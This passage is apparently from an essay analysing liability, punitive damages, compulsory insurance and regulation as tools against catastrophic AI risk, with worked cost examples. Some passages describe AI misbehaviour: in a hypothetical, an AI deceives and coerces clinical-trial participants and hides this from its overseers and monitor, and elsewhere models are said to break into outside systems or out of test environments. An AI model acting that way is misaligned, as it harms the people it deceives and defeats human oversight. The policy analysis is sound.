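Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release, even if the extra profit is small and the extra expected harm is $40 billion.

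Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. Suppose the developer has $900 billion, either release has a 1% chance of causing harm larger than that, and the riskier release would earn an extra $500 million. If choosing the safer release makes the developer ten percentage points more likely to avoid liability for that harm, it saves an expected $900 million (10% × 1% × $900 billion), which makes it the better choice.

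Ramakrishnan adds that a negligence rule gives a company's lawyers more influence, because they can tell its leaders that better tests and safeguards offer some protection against bankruptcy. Under strict liability, that argument fails, and the decision about tests and safeguards may fall to programmers and businesspeople who are less sensitive to such risks.

In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column shows each programme's cost plus the damages the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

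| Programme | Cost | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society should want the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic one because it has the lowest total expected cost to the developer. Under negligence, if courts clear any developer that adopts the advanced programme, the developer pays $50 million for it and avoids all damages. This costs less than the basic programme plus expected liability, so the developer chooses the advanced programme, a better result than under strict liability.

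The figures do not support Ramakrishnan's view that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. If courts clear only developers with the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million, while the basic programme still costs $60 million including expected damages. The developer will therefore choose the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. It would take more precautions if courts set a less demanding standard.

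The argument also assumes that a jury might clear a developer after a trillion-dollar disaster. Ramakrishnan accepts that the chance of this may be small but thinks so much is at stake that even a modest improvement would matter. However, hindsight makes juries harsher, and a careful developer might not have accepted a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage.

Economists also disagree about the general result. Shavell assumes that precautions cost effort or inconvenience, not money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the result depends on this assumption, and that a company takes more care under strict liability than under negligence if precautions cost money. One reason may be that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway. This effect is tiny when bankruptcy is unlikely. In Case B, the developer has a 0.04% chance of losing everything after it completes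 the assessment, so the effect reduces the true cost of a $100 million assessment by only $40,000.

Conditional strict liability has the same advantage as negligence, because a developer avoids it by completing the required assessment. But the developer would then have no reason to prefer the $1 trillion risk to the $5 trillion one, so lawmakers should let victims sue it for negligence in choosing how to release the model.

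### Charging for the risk in smaller cases

Weil proposes that courts make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages in what Weil calls near misses. These are accidents in which an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but the circumstances suggest that the harm could have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting people honestly, it deceives and coerces some into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and a less capable AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant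 would receive $20 million in punitive damages, and the company would pay slightly more than $2 billion in total.

The participants would collect 200 times their losses for a danger that mostly threatened other people. This could encourage victims to bring difficult cases, but it would also be a windfall. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses diverting part of the money into an AI safety fund, which would need legislation.

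### The formula

Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer made its decision.
- CP is the plaintiff's own loss.
- CT is the total expected harm of the kind that the developer can pay for.
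- EP measures how far preventing the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce it by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries the developer can pay for.

The last fraction directs more of the money to accidents that are informative about the larger danger. Suppose the drug trial system injured half of its victims by deceiving them (EP = 1) and the other half through simple arithmetic errors (EP = 0.2). If both groups suffered equal losses, EA would be 0.6. The people it deceived would share about $1.67 billion, and the others about $330 million.

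CT is more troublesome because the formula uses expected harm, but Weil also describes the task as estimating how much harm the system has actually done, and the drug trial example uses actual harm. The choice makes a large difference if the small accident was unlikely. If the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a $2 billion award means the company expected to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the company to expect to pay the full $2 billion.

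Case B shows how this affects the decision to assess. Suppose the weakness that could lead to the $500 billion attack could also lead to a $50 million one, and the assessment reduces the probability of the smaller attack from 10% to 4%. Every injury is equally informative about the larger risk, so the last fraction in the formula is 1.

| | Developer skips | Developer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophic harm (N) | $500 million | $200 million |
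| Expected harm from the smaller attack | $5 million | $2 million |
| Punitive award, if CT is expected harm | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected punitive damages | $500 million | $200 million |
| Punitive award, if CT is actual harm | $500 million | $200 million |
| Expected punitive damages | $50 million | $8 million |

If courts base punitive damages on expected harm, complying saves the developer $300 million in expected punitive damages, three times the cost of the assessment. If they use actual harm, it saves $42 million. Adding $3 million for the smaller attack and $24 million for the larger one brings the saving to $69 million, which is less than the $100 million cost of the assessment, so the developer skips it. Weil's proposal therefore works in this example only if the jury can estimate how likely both the small accident and the catastrophe were.

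### Legal obstacles

American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil would drop this requirement, because even a careful company can create a risk of harm too large for it to pay for. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made a respectable economic case for doing so in the 1990s, arguing that punitive damages should make up for the times when a wrongdoer escapes paying. But Weil concedes that courts did not follow their advice and are unlikely to make the change for AI. State legislatures could change the rule instead.

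Deliberately skipping a required assessment might meet the existing requirement. A legislature could also limit the damages Weil proposes to developers that skip the assessment, which would depart less from current law.

The constitutional limits on punitive damages are a harder problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case, a group that includes almost everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe.

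*TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more helpful to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much greater harm. But TXO had deliberately tried to cheat another company, whereas most developers do not intend to cause a catastrophe. Weil hopes a statute would help by clearly warning companies what they might owe, since fair notice is one of the Court's main concerns. A statute would not remove the limit on punishing a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

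### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

A jury would also have to estimate the catastrophic risk, and experts can easily disagree about it by a factor of ten. In the clinical trial case, if the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million.

Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate N. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, testers would estimate the probability that it is able to do so and the probability that it would if it could. They would multiply these by the harm and add up the results. The total would be a minimum figure for N, since the testers might have overlooked other dangers. The near miss could help them choose which dangers to study, but they should not use it to raise their estimate of what the developer ought to have known.

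A required assessment would produce much of this evidence before release. But the damages Weil proposes would give developers more reason not to look for danger, since a developer that estimates a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe has given future plaintiffs the basis for a $2 billion claim. A court could counter this by adopting the highest reasonable estimate of the risk against any developer that skipped the assessment.

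The first of Weil's two replies to the general objection is that every policy for reducing AI risk, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, depends on some estimate of the risk. A jury at least has evidence from an actual accident, while a regulator must decide before one happens. This is fair, but a regulator can require a cheap and obviously useful test without deciding whether the risk is 0.02% or 0.2%.

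The second reply is that juries need not be accurate in each case. If their errors are random, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount on average. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering without a precise method. But the research on hindsight suggests that their errors would mostly go against the developer.

Robin Hanson, an economist, has proposed a simpler formula that leaves juries less discretion. It raises punitive damages for each item an accident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil objects that the items are not really yes-or-no questions, that there is no good reason to weight them equally, and that the result would track the actual risk only loosely. However, Weil thinks a legislature could enact a fixed formula if someone devised one with quantities that juries could easily estimate. Developers could then predict what they would owe.

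Some risks would still be too large. Weil gives the example of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess regulations, so eight billion deaths would count as a loss of $80,000 trillion. One millionth of that is $80 billion, twice what the developer in Case B can pay, even without counting future generations. Courts usually award less than $10 million for a death, but even at $5 million per death, the expected loss would equal all of the developer's assets.

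### Hiding the warning signs

Weil's damages also give developers a reason to prevent near misses, but Weil acknowledges that developers could do this without preventing catastrophes. For example, a developer might train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials but leave it just as likely to deceive people when it could do more harm.

The formula partly removes the incentive to reduce only the smaller risk that would trigger punitive damages. Suppose the developer in Case B skips the assessment but adds a cheap filter that halves the probability of the smaller attack to 5% and does nothing about the larger one. Expected harm from the smaller attack falls to $2.5 million, so the punitive award rises from $5 billion to $10 billion. Expected punitive damages are still $500 million, so the filter saves the developer almost nothing. If the jury bases the award on actual harm instead,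 expected punitive damages fall from $50 million to $25 million, and the developer profits from hiding the larger risk.

Even the better version fails if the developer is good enough at suppressing small accidents. Weil notes that the developer would owe no punitive damages if it eliminated them entirely. Deterrence weakens well before that point, because the developer has only $40 billion and the award under the formula exceeds that once the probability of the smaller attack drops below 1.25%. At a probability of 0.5%, the award would be $100 billion, but the developer would expect to pay only 0.5% of $40 billion, or $200 million. The filter has reduced its expected punitive damages by $300 million without making the catastrophe any less likely.

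Weil told Filan that the scheme does not need many accidents to work, and in principle needs none. Developers only have to expect that a dangerous model would probably cause a near miss before a catastrophe. If that makes them careful enough, they may never have to pay the damages. Weil also doubts that a developer could be sure in advance that a model would fail only catastrophically, because a slightly different version might fail in a smaller way. For example, a model might have ambitious goals but lack the ability to achieve them, or it might pursue an immediate task even if doing so would get it caught afterwards.

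Recent events partly support this. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing without causing a catastrophe. But punitive damages usually require a valid claim for ordinary damages, which a company may lack if a model enters its database but destroys nothing. Legislators would have to create a claim for such cases before Weil's punitive damages could apply.

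Weil concedes that punitive damages would not work for catastrophes that developers expect to come without warning, and that other policies would have to address them. For example, a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would produce no earlier victims. Its developer would still face a civil penalty for skipping the assessment.

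## What insurance can and cannot cover

Compulsory liability insurance could make developers pay now for the risk of a future catastrophe. An insurer charges a premium every year, whether or not a disaster happens, and charges more if one seems more likely. Before selling a policy, it can ask for the developer's risk assessment, then raise the price or refuse cover if there is none. The law would have to require the insurance, because a judgment-proof developer has little reason to insure against losses it could never pay.

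### What a premium could do in Case B

In Case B, the $100 million assessment cuts the risk of a $500 billion attack from 0.1% to 0.04%, and the developer has only $40 billion. Suppose all developers are strictly liable, victims always win, and the insurer pays first, with the developer paying as much of the rest as it can. The premium equals the insurer's expected loss.

| Amount insured | Premium without the assessment | Premium with the assessment | Developer's total saving from the assessment |
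|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $24 million |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $0.8 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $8 million | $36 million |
| $127 billion | $127 million | $51 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $300 million |

In every row except the last, the total includes $24 million that the developer saves by being less likely to lose its own assets. The assessment pays for itself only if the policy covers about $127 billion, and no insurer sells a policy that large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that the largest liability and property policies cover a few billion dollars each, and that a company with several has at most about $20 billion of cover.

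Refusing cover is a stronger tool than a surcharge. If a developer cannot lawfully release a model without insurance, an insurer that demands the assessment can block the release, however small the policy. But the insurer may not want to demand it, because a rival could win the customer by not requiring it. With $20 billion at stake, the assessment saves the insurer an expected $12 million but costs the developer $100 million. A statute could prevent this by forbidding insurers to cover a model without the required assessment.

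Real premiums for unfamiliar risks are also much higher than those in the table. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI catastrophes might cost 6% to 10% of the amount insured. If a $2 billion policy cost 10% without the assessment and 6% with it, the assessment would save the developer $80 million in premiums and $104 million in total, just enough to be worthwhile.

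### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if companies were too careless to begin with and the insurer does enough to outweigh the moral hazard. The insurer can do this by inspecting the company, setting conditions, adjusting the premium or making the company pay part of each loss.

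Trout thinks frontier developers meet the first condition because they are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and each would like its rivals to pay for safety research that benefits everyone. Trout expects insurance to do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies, since Google or Microsoft could pay $20 billion without insurance. Insurance could do more about the problem at smaller developers.

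To meet the second condition, Trout would make the mandate narrow and demanding:

- It would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophic risks.
- Each developer would need about $2 billion of cover or more, so that the insurer could not afford to wait for accidents before studying the risk.
- The insurer could not exclude the harms insurers usually avoid, such as biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure.
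- The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.
- A developer could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its own parent company. A captive would hardly refuse to cover its parent's next model.

Trout thinks a broad mandate for $100 million of cover would achieve much less, because insurers would spread their attention over many customers, exclude the worst harms and wait to learn from claims what to charge. Such a mandate could also be wasteful. According to an abstract on LexBlog, the law professor Mark Geistfeld argues that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, so a large expansion of strict liability would make people pay twice for the same protection. This objection is weaker against a mandate limited to catastrophes.

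The insurance mandate also depends on developers being liable for harm. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that if developers do not have to pay for the harm they cause, premiums will not reflect the risk, even if insurance is compulsory. A safe harbour that excused developers from most claims would therefore weaken compulsory insurance too.

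Trout prefers strict liability for these risks. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses either by making the model safer or by helping the developer win in court, and the second may be cheaper.

### Four reasons a harm may be uninsurable

People often call AI catastrophes "uninsurable", but this can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

| Why insurers cannot cover the harm | Would a larger pool help? | Would a state guarantee help? |
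|---|---|---|
| It is too large | Yes, up to a point | Yes, up to what the state can pay |
| Many customers would claim at once | Only if the pool includes unrelated risks | Yes |
| Nobody has data on past losses | No | It pays victims but does not reveal the right price |
| Nobody would survive to receive the money | No | No |

American property and liability insurers have a combined surplus of around $1.1 trillion to absorb unexpected losses of every kind, from hurricanes to lawsuits. The attack in Case B would use up almost half of it. Insurers can enlarge the pool with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high returns but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds still provide only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). A government can pay for larger disasters because it can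 borrow and tax afterwards, but some losses would strain any government. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion.

Insurers need more capital to cover losses that are likely to happen together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $10 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a total loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely have more than 20. If all the customers instead rely on one AI model whose failure would hit them all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital in the second. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so adding more AI users to the pool may only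 make the problem worse. Adding earthquake or shipping policies would help, unless the AI failure also led to claims on those policies. A state can spread the loss over all its taxpayers and many years.

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so insurers have no catastrophic losses from which to calculate a price. However, insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters fairly well when they knew what to look for. A 1981 analysis of nuclear insurance premiums implied that insurers expected one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated one every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

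Insurers are much worse at pricing dangers they have not considered. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. A required risk assessment could show insurers which dangers to price, even if it could not give exact probabilities.

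No insurance pool or guarantee can compensate anyone after human extinction, but a developer could still pay for the risk beforehand. Trout suggests that governments could charge premiums for disasters that commercial insurers cannot cover and spend the money on safety. For extinction, such a premium would in effect be a tax on creating the risk. Trout and colleagues add that insuring smaller disasters with the same causes may also make extinction less likely.

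### What happened in the Texas oilfields

The best evidence that such a requirement can work comes from oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied Texas, where small producers could pollute, go bankrupt and leave the state to clean up. A 2001 law required every producer to post a bond guaranteeing money for environmental costs. Producers typically bought the bond from a private company. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that the price depended on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

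The state's regulator had assigned each producer a month for renewing its annual licence. The bond requirement took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only at its next renewal. Boomhower could therefore compare similar companies that became subject to the rule at different times, for reasons unrelated to how safely they operated.

The share of producers leaving the industry at renewal rose from about 11% to 16%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. In the year after the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. Output at smaller producers fell by about 5%. Companies that left abandoned about 0.025 unplugged wells for every lease they operated, down from about 0.08. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

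These improvements were large, but they came partly from driving out the companies with the worst records and moving production to bigger, cleaner ones. An insurance mandate for AI could similarly leave fewer developers, which might be safer but would reduce competition. The Texas producers were also very different from frontier developers. There were more than 8,000 of them, 60% had annual revenue below about $251,000, and bond sellers could look up their past violations. The cost of plugging a well is also predictable, unlike the cost of a biological attack.

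The requirement did not permanently solve the problem either. The number of abandoned wells in Texas was still growing in 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026), and raising the bond amounts would require the state legislature to act. In the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas, the money set aside covers less than 2% of an expected $151.3 billion in cleanup costs, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Large companies also shed these costs by transferring wells of little value to smaller, less profitable companies, according to research in four states, including Texas, described in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Similarly, a fixed amount of compulsory cover for AI could become inadequate as models grow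 more powerful.

### The nuclear scheme, layer by layer

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because a reactor accident could cost more than any insurer can pay. American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. For large reactors it now works in three layers:

- **Private insurance.** The operator buys $500 million of cover for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
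- **The whole industry.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator has to contribute, including those that had nothing to do with the accident. Trout and colleagues put this layer at roughly $13 billion. Since an inflation adjustment in October 2023, the maximum has been about $158 million per reactor, which comes to about $15 billion for some 95 reactors. An operator pays at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.
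- **The government.** The Act caps the industry's liability at the sum of the first two layers. Above that, Congress has promised to do what is necessary to compensate the public, but it has not set aside any money or fixed an amount. It could use taxes or charge the industry more.

Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant. No accident has yet reached the industry layer.

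Supporters say the scheme has made reactors safer. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings tend to match those of the federal regulator and the industry's own safety institute, so the surcharges appear to reflect real differences in risk. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout gives insurers considerable credit for a more than tenfold fall in serious safety incidents. But federal inspectors were also checking the plants, and the industry set up its safety institute after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to insurance.

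Critics object that the liability cap gives nuclear operators free protection against the largest accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that this protection was worth about $22 million per reactor each year. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000, but warned that any such estimate was highly uncertain. The two figures differ mainly because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is.

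Both sides have a point, because the Act treats each part of the risk differently. In the first layer, an operator with poor safety pays a higher premium. In the industry layer, careful and careless operators owe the same amount per reactor, although each has a reason to watch the others. Above the cap, an operator saves no money by making the worst accidents less severe.

An AI version would have far fewer companies to share the cost. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, and the one that caused the disaster might already be bankrupt. Even if all five paid, the first two layers together would cover only about 3% of the harm in Case B. The state would be responsible for almost everything else, so it should require the assessment in return for its guarantee.

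### What developers can buy in 2026

Most insurance coverage for AI harm is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. For example, if a company's AI agent gives a customer bad financial advice, the insurer may have to pay under the company's ordinary professional liability policy. Insurers have often not charged for this risk or asked about it.

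Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Several start-ups now sell policies that expressly cover AI, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Trout joined after completing the research for the 2025 paper. Trout and colleagues think businesses using AI agents could buy billions of dollars of such cover by 2030, but only if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and test the systems they insure.

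Cover for catastrophes is much scarcer. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer will pay for a single mistake. Trout expects that a few specialist insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a very high price, but that the market would probably fail for amounts well above $500 million. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face, even though those lawsuits concern harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

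A legislature that simply ordered developers to buy $2 billion of cover might halt AI development, because nobody would sell them the cover. Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Frontier developers would pay premiums based on their size and riskiness, and cover one another's catastrophic losses. Nuclear operators already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, for damage to their own plants.

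A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would know the technology better than an ordinary insurer, partly because the developers could lend it their engineers. If Anthropic's premiums helped pay for OpenAI's accidents, Anthropic would want OpenAI to test its models properly. Any surplus would go back to the members or into safety research. If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could force insurance companies to form a joint pool instead, probably with higher premiums.

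However, a mutual would have a handful of rivals supervise one another. They might all prefer cheap assessments and vote for lenient standards, or use strict ones to keep out a newcomer. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. US law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a competitor arbitrarily. Neither protection helps if all the members agree to be lenient. The law would have to set minimum standards for the assessment, and the mutual's staff would need enough independence to reject a member's work. The members' models may also share flaws, so a mutual does not solve the problem of correlated losses.

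### The warning from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. They base this on more than two decades of insurance against hacking, which they think did little to reduce the danger.

Cyber insurers lacked data because companies kept most attacks secret, and the data they had went out of date as hackers changed their methods. After an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They also found it hard to check a customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, partly because customers disliked intrusive inspections and could switch to another insurer. Premiums mainly reflected a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

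Insurers were also unsure which precautions worked. They could have learned from their own claims, but the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept the findings out of the record. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise protect developers from lawsuits without protecting the public from AI. They prefer to start with mandatory reporting, which would give insurers and regulators better data.

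Trout accepts much of this but argues that crude premiums can still do some good. If the premium rises with the number of people using a model, a developer has a reason to release a dangerous model less widely. This is true, but it does not help with a skipped assessment, because a developer whose premium is based on revenue pays the same amount whether or not it tested the model.

Insurers can set useful conditions for coverage even when they cannot price the risk accurately. Cyber insurers eventually agreed to require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits the insurance market with helping to make this standard practice. Many cyber insurers now also scan their customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual questionnaire. An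 AI insurer could similarly demand the required assessment and have its own experts attack the model before agreeing to cover it. With only a few developers to insure and billions of dollars at stake, it could afford much closer inspections than a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers.

Developers could still look for the least demanding insurer. Trout would prevent this by having a single specialised insurer, either the mutual or the joint pool, so that a developer it turned down could not get cover elsewhere. But if no developer can release a model without cover, that insurer would in effect decide which models reach the market, as a licensing authority would.

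## Whether liability can replace a supervisor or only support one

Whether a legislature needs both liability and a supervisor depends on how the two interact. Economists call two policies substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful.

In Case A, the $100 million assessment reduces the risk of a $20 billion attack from 1% to 0.4%. Under conditional strict liability, a developer that skips it faces expected damages of $200 million if victims always win. Suppose a supervisor also catches enough skipped assessments to make the expected civil penalty $110 million. Either threat alone is enough to make the developer do the assessment, so adding the other achieves nothing. Liability and supervision are substitutes here, and the legislature can choose the cheaper one.

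In Case B, the attack would cost $500 billion but the developer has only $40 billion to lose, so under the same liability rule it expects to lose $40 million by skipping the assessment. A supervisor with few inspectors might add an expected penalty of $70 million. Liability and supervision are complements here, because neither expected loss alone exceeds the $100 million cost of the assessment, but together they come to $110 million. The developer therefore does the assessment, and society is $200 million better off.

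### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, who also analysed the judgment-proof problem, compared the two systems in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). The comparison rests on four factors:

| Factor | Favours liability if | Favours supervision if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows more than the authority | The authority knows more than the company |
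| Ability to pay | The company can pay for all the harm | The harm exceeds the company's assets |
| Chance of escaping a lawsuit | Victims know who harmed them and will sue | The harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace |
| Running costs | Accidents are rare, so few cases reach court | Checking companies costs little compared with litigation |

Developers know their own models best, and Weil concludes that government agencies are poorly placed to write safety rules for them. But the danger also depends on facts outside the model. Government scientists may know more than a software company about whether a model's advice would help someone build a biological weapon. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a Senate committee aide who would have national security experts test for help with biological or nuclear weapons,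 while outside specialists might test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

Standard safety documentation can also reduce the developer's advantage in knowledge. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify safety claims and to establish liability after an accident. The documentation they propose would inform both a supervisor and a court.

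Knowledge is of little use if the developer misjudges the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a version of the "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that wrongly believe their models are safe. Suppose five developers have similar models with a true attack risk of 1%, and estimate it at 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.4% and 1.8%. The average estimate is correct, but in Case A the most optimistic developer expects skipping the assessment to cost it only $40 million in damages, so it does so and releases first. A supervisor can make that developer run the assessment even if its leaders believe the model is safe.

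A developer is more likely to be able to pay for the damage from an attack on one hospital than from a catastrophe, which favours liability for the first and supervision for the second. The chance of escaping a lawsuit also depends on the harm. A hospital knows that it was attacked and has good reason to find out how, but van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. They add that tort law handles some harms to society badly, such as election interference, because nobody suffers an injury that a court can easily price.

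Liability usually costs less to run than supervision, because a supervisor has to check every company, while courts deal only with the ones that cause harm. But frontier AI has unusually few companies to check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If supervising them cost $100 million a year, preventing one skipped assessment a year in Case B would save twice that amount. Litigation is also expensive, and cases can take years or even decades. Most settle before a court decides what reasonable care requires.

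Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation, with a lower required minimum of care than if it used regulation alone. A supervisor cannot tailor its rule to every company, so a very strict rule would burden the safest ones. A moderate rule makes companies that liability does not deter take some care, and liability gives the others a reason to do more.

### When nobody knows what the courts will require

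Negligence law works best if a company knows how careful it has to be, because it can then meet the standard and owe nothing. In practice, courts decide after the accident what was reasonable. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson studied this problem in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). Uncertainty about the standard can make a company too careful, since each extra precaution improves its chances in court, or too careless, since it may win anyway.

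The shorter assessment in Case A shows both effects. It costs $30 million, reduces the risk of an attack to 0.6%, and is the best choice for society. The table compares a situation where testing greatly affects the victims' chances in court with one where it hardly does.

| | No assessment | Short assessment | Full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the assessment | $0 | $30 million | $100 million |
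| Expected harm | $200 million | $120 million | $80 million |
| Total cost to society | $200 million | $150 million | $180 million |
| Victims' chance of winning, if testing matters a lot | 90% | 70% | 10% |
| Developer's expected cost | $180 million | $114 million | $108 million |
| Victims' chance of winning, if testing matters little | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Developer's expected cost | $50 million | $54 million | $108 million |

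If courts give testing a lot of weight, the developer pays for the full assessment, although the short one would be better for society. If courts give it little weight, the developer skips testing altogether.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson show that regulation can correct such errors. A rule that requires at least the short assessment costs the developer in the last row only $4 million and saves society $50 million. The rule alone does not stop a nervous developer from testing too much, but courts could treat it as a guide to reasonable care. If victims then won only 20% of the time against a developer that had done the short assessment, the developer's expected cost would fall to $54 million and it would no longer pay for the full assessment.

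Like Shavell, they conclude that the required minimum should be lower than it would be without liability. This is encouraging for AI because a supervisor could start by requiring a few obviously useful tests without first working out the ideal assessment.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which is modelled on controls over nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, warns that without common standards, courts "face greater uncertainty in determining liability". It proposes that government scientists and security agencies sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and publish the levels within six months.

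### Who would write the requirement

If developers are liable for skipping a required assessment, someone must decide which models the rule covers, which dangers developers have to look for and how hard the testers must try, and must keep the rule up to date. A list of tests from 2023 might have included whether a chatbot would explain a cyberattack, but not whether a model would break out of the test environment. Unconditional strict liability does not need a rule about assessments, because the developer pays for harm whatever tests it ran.

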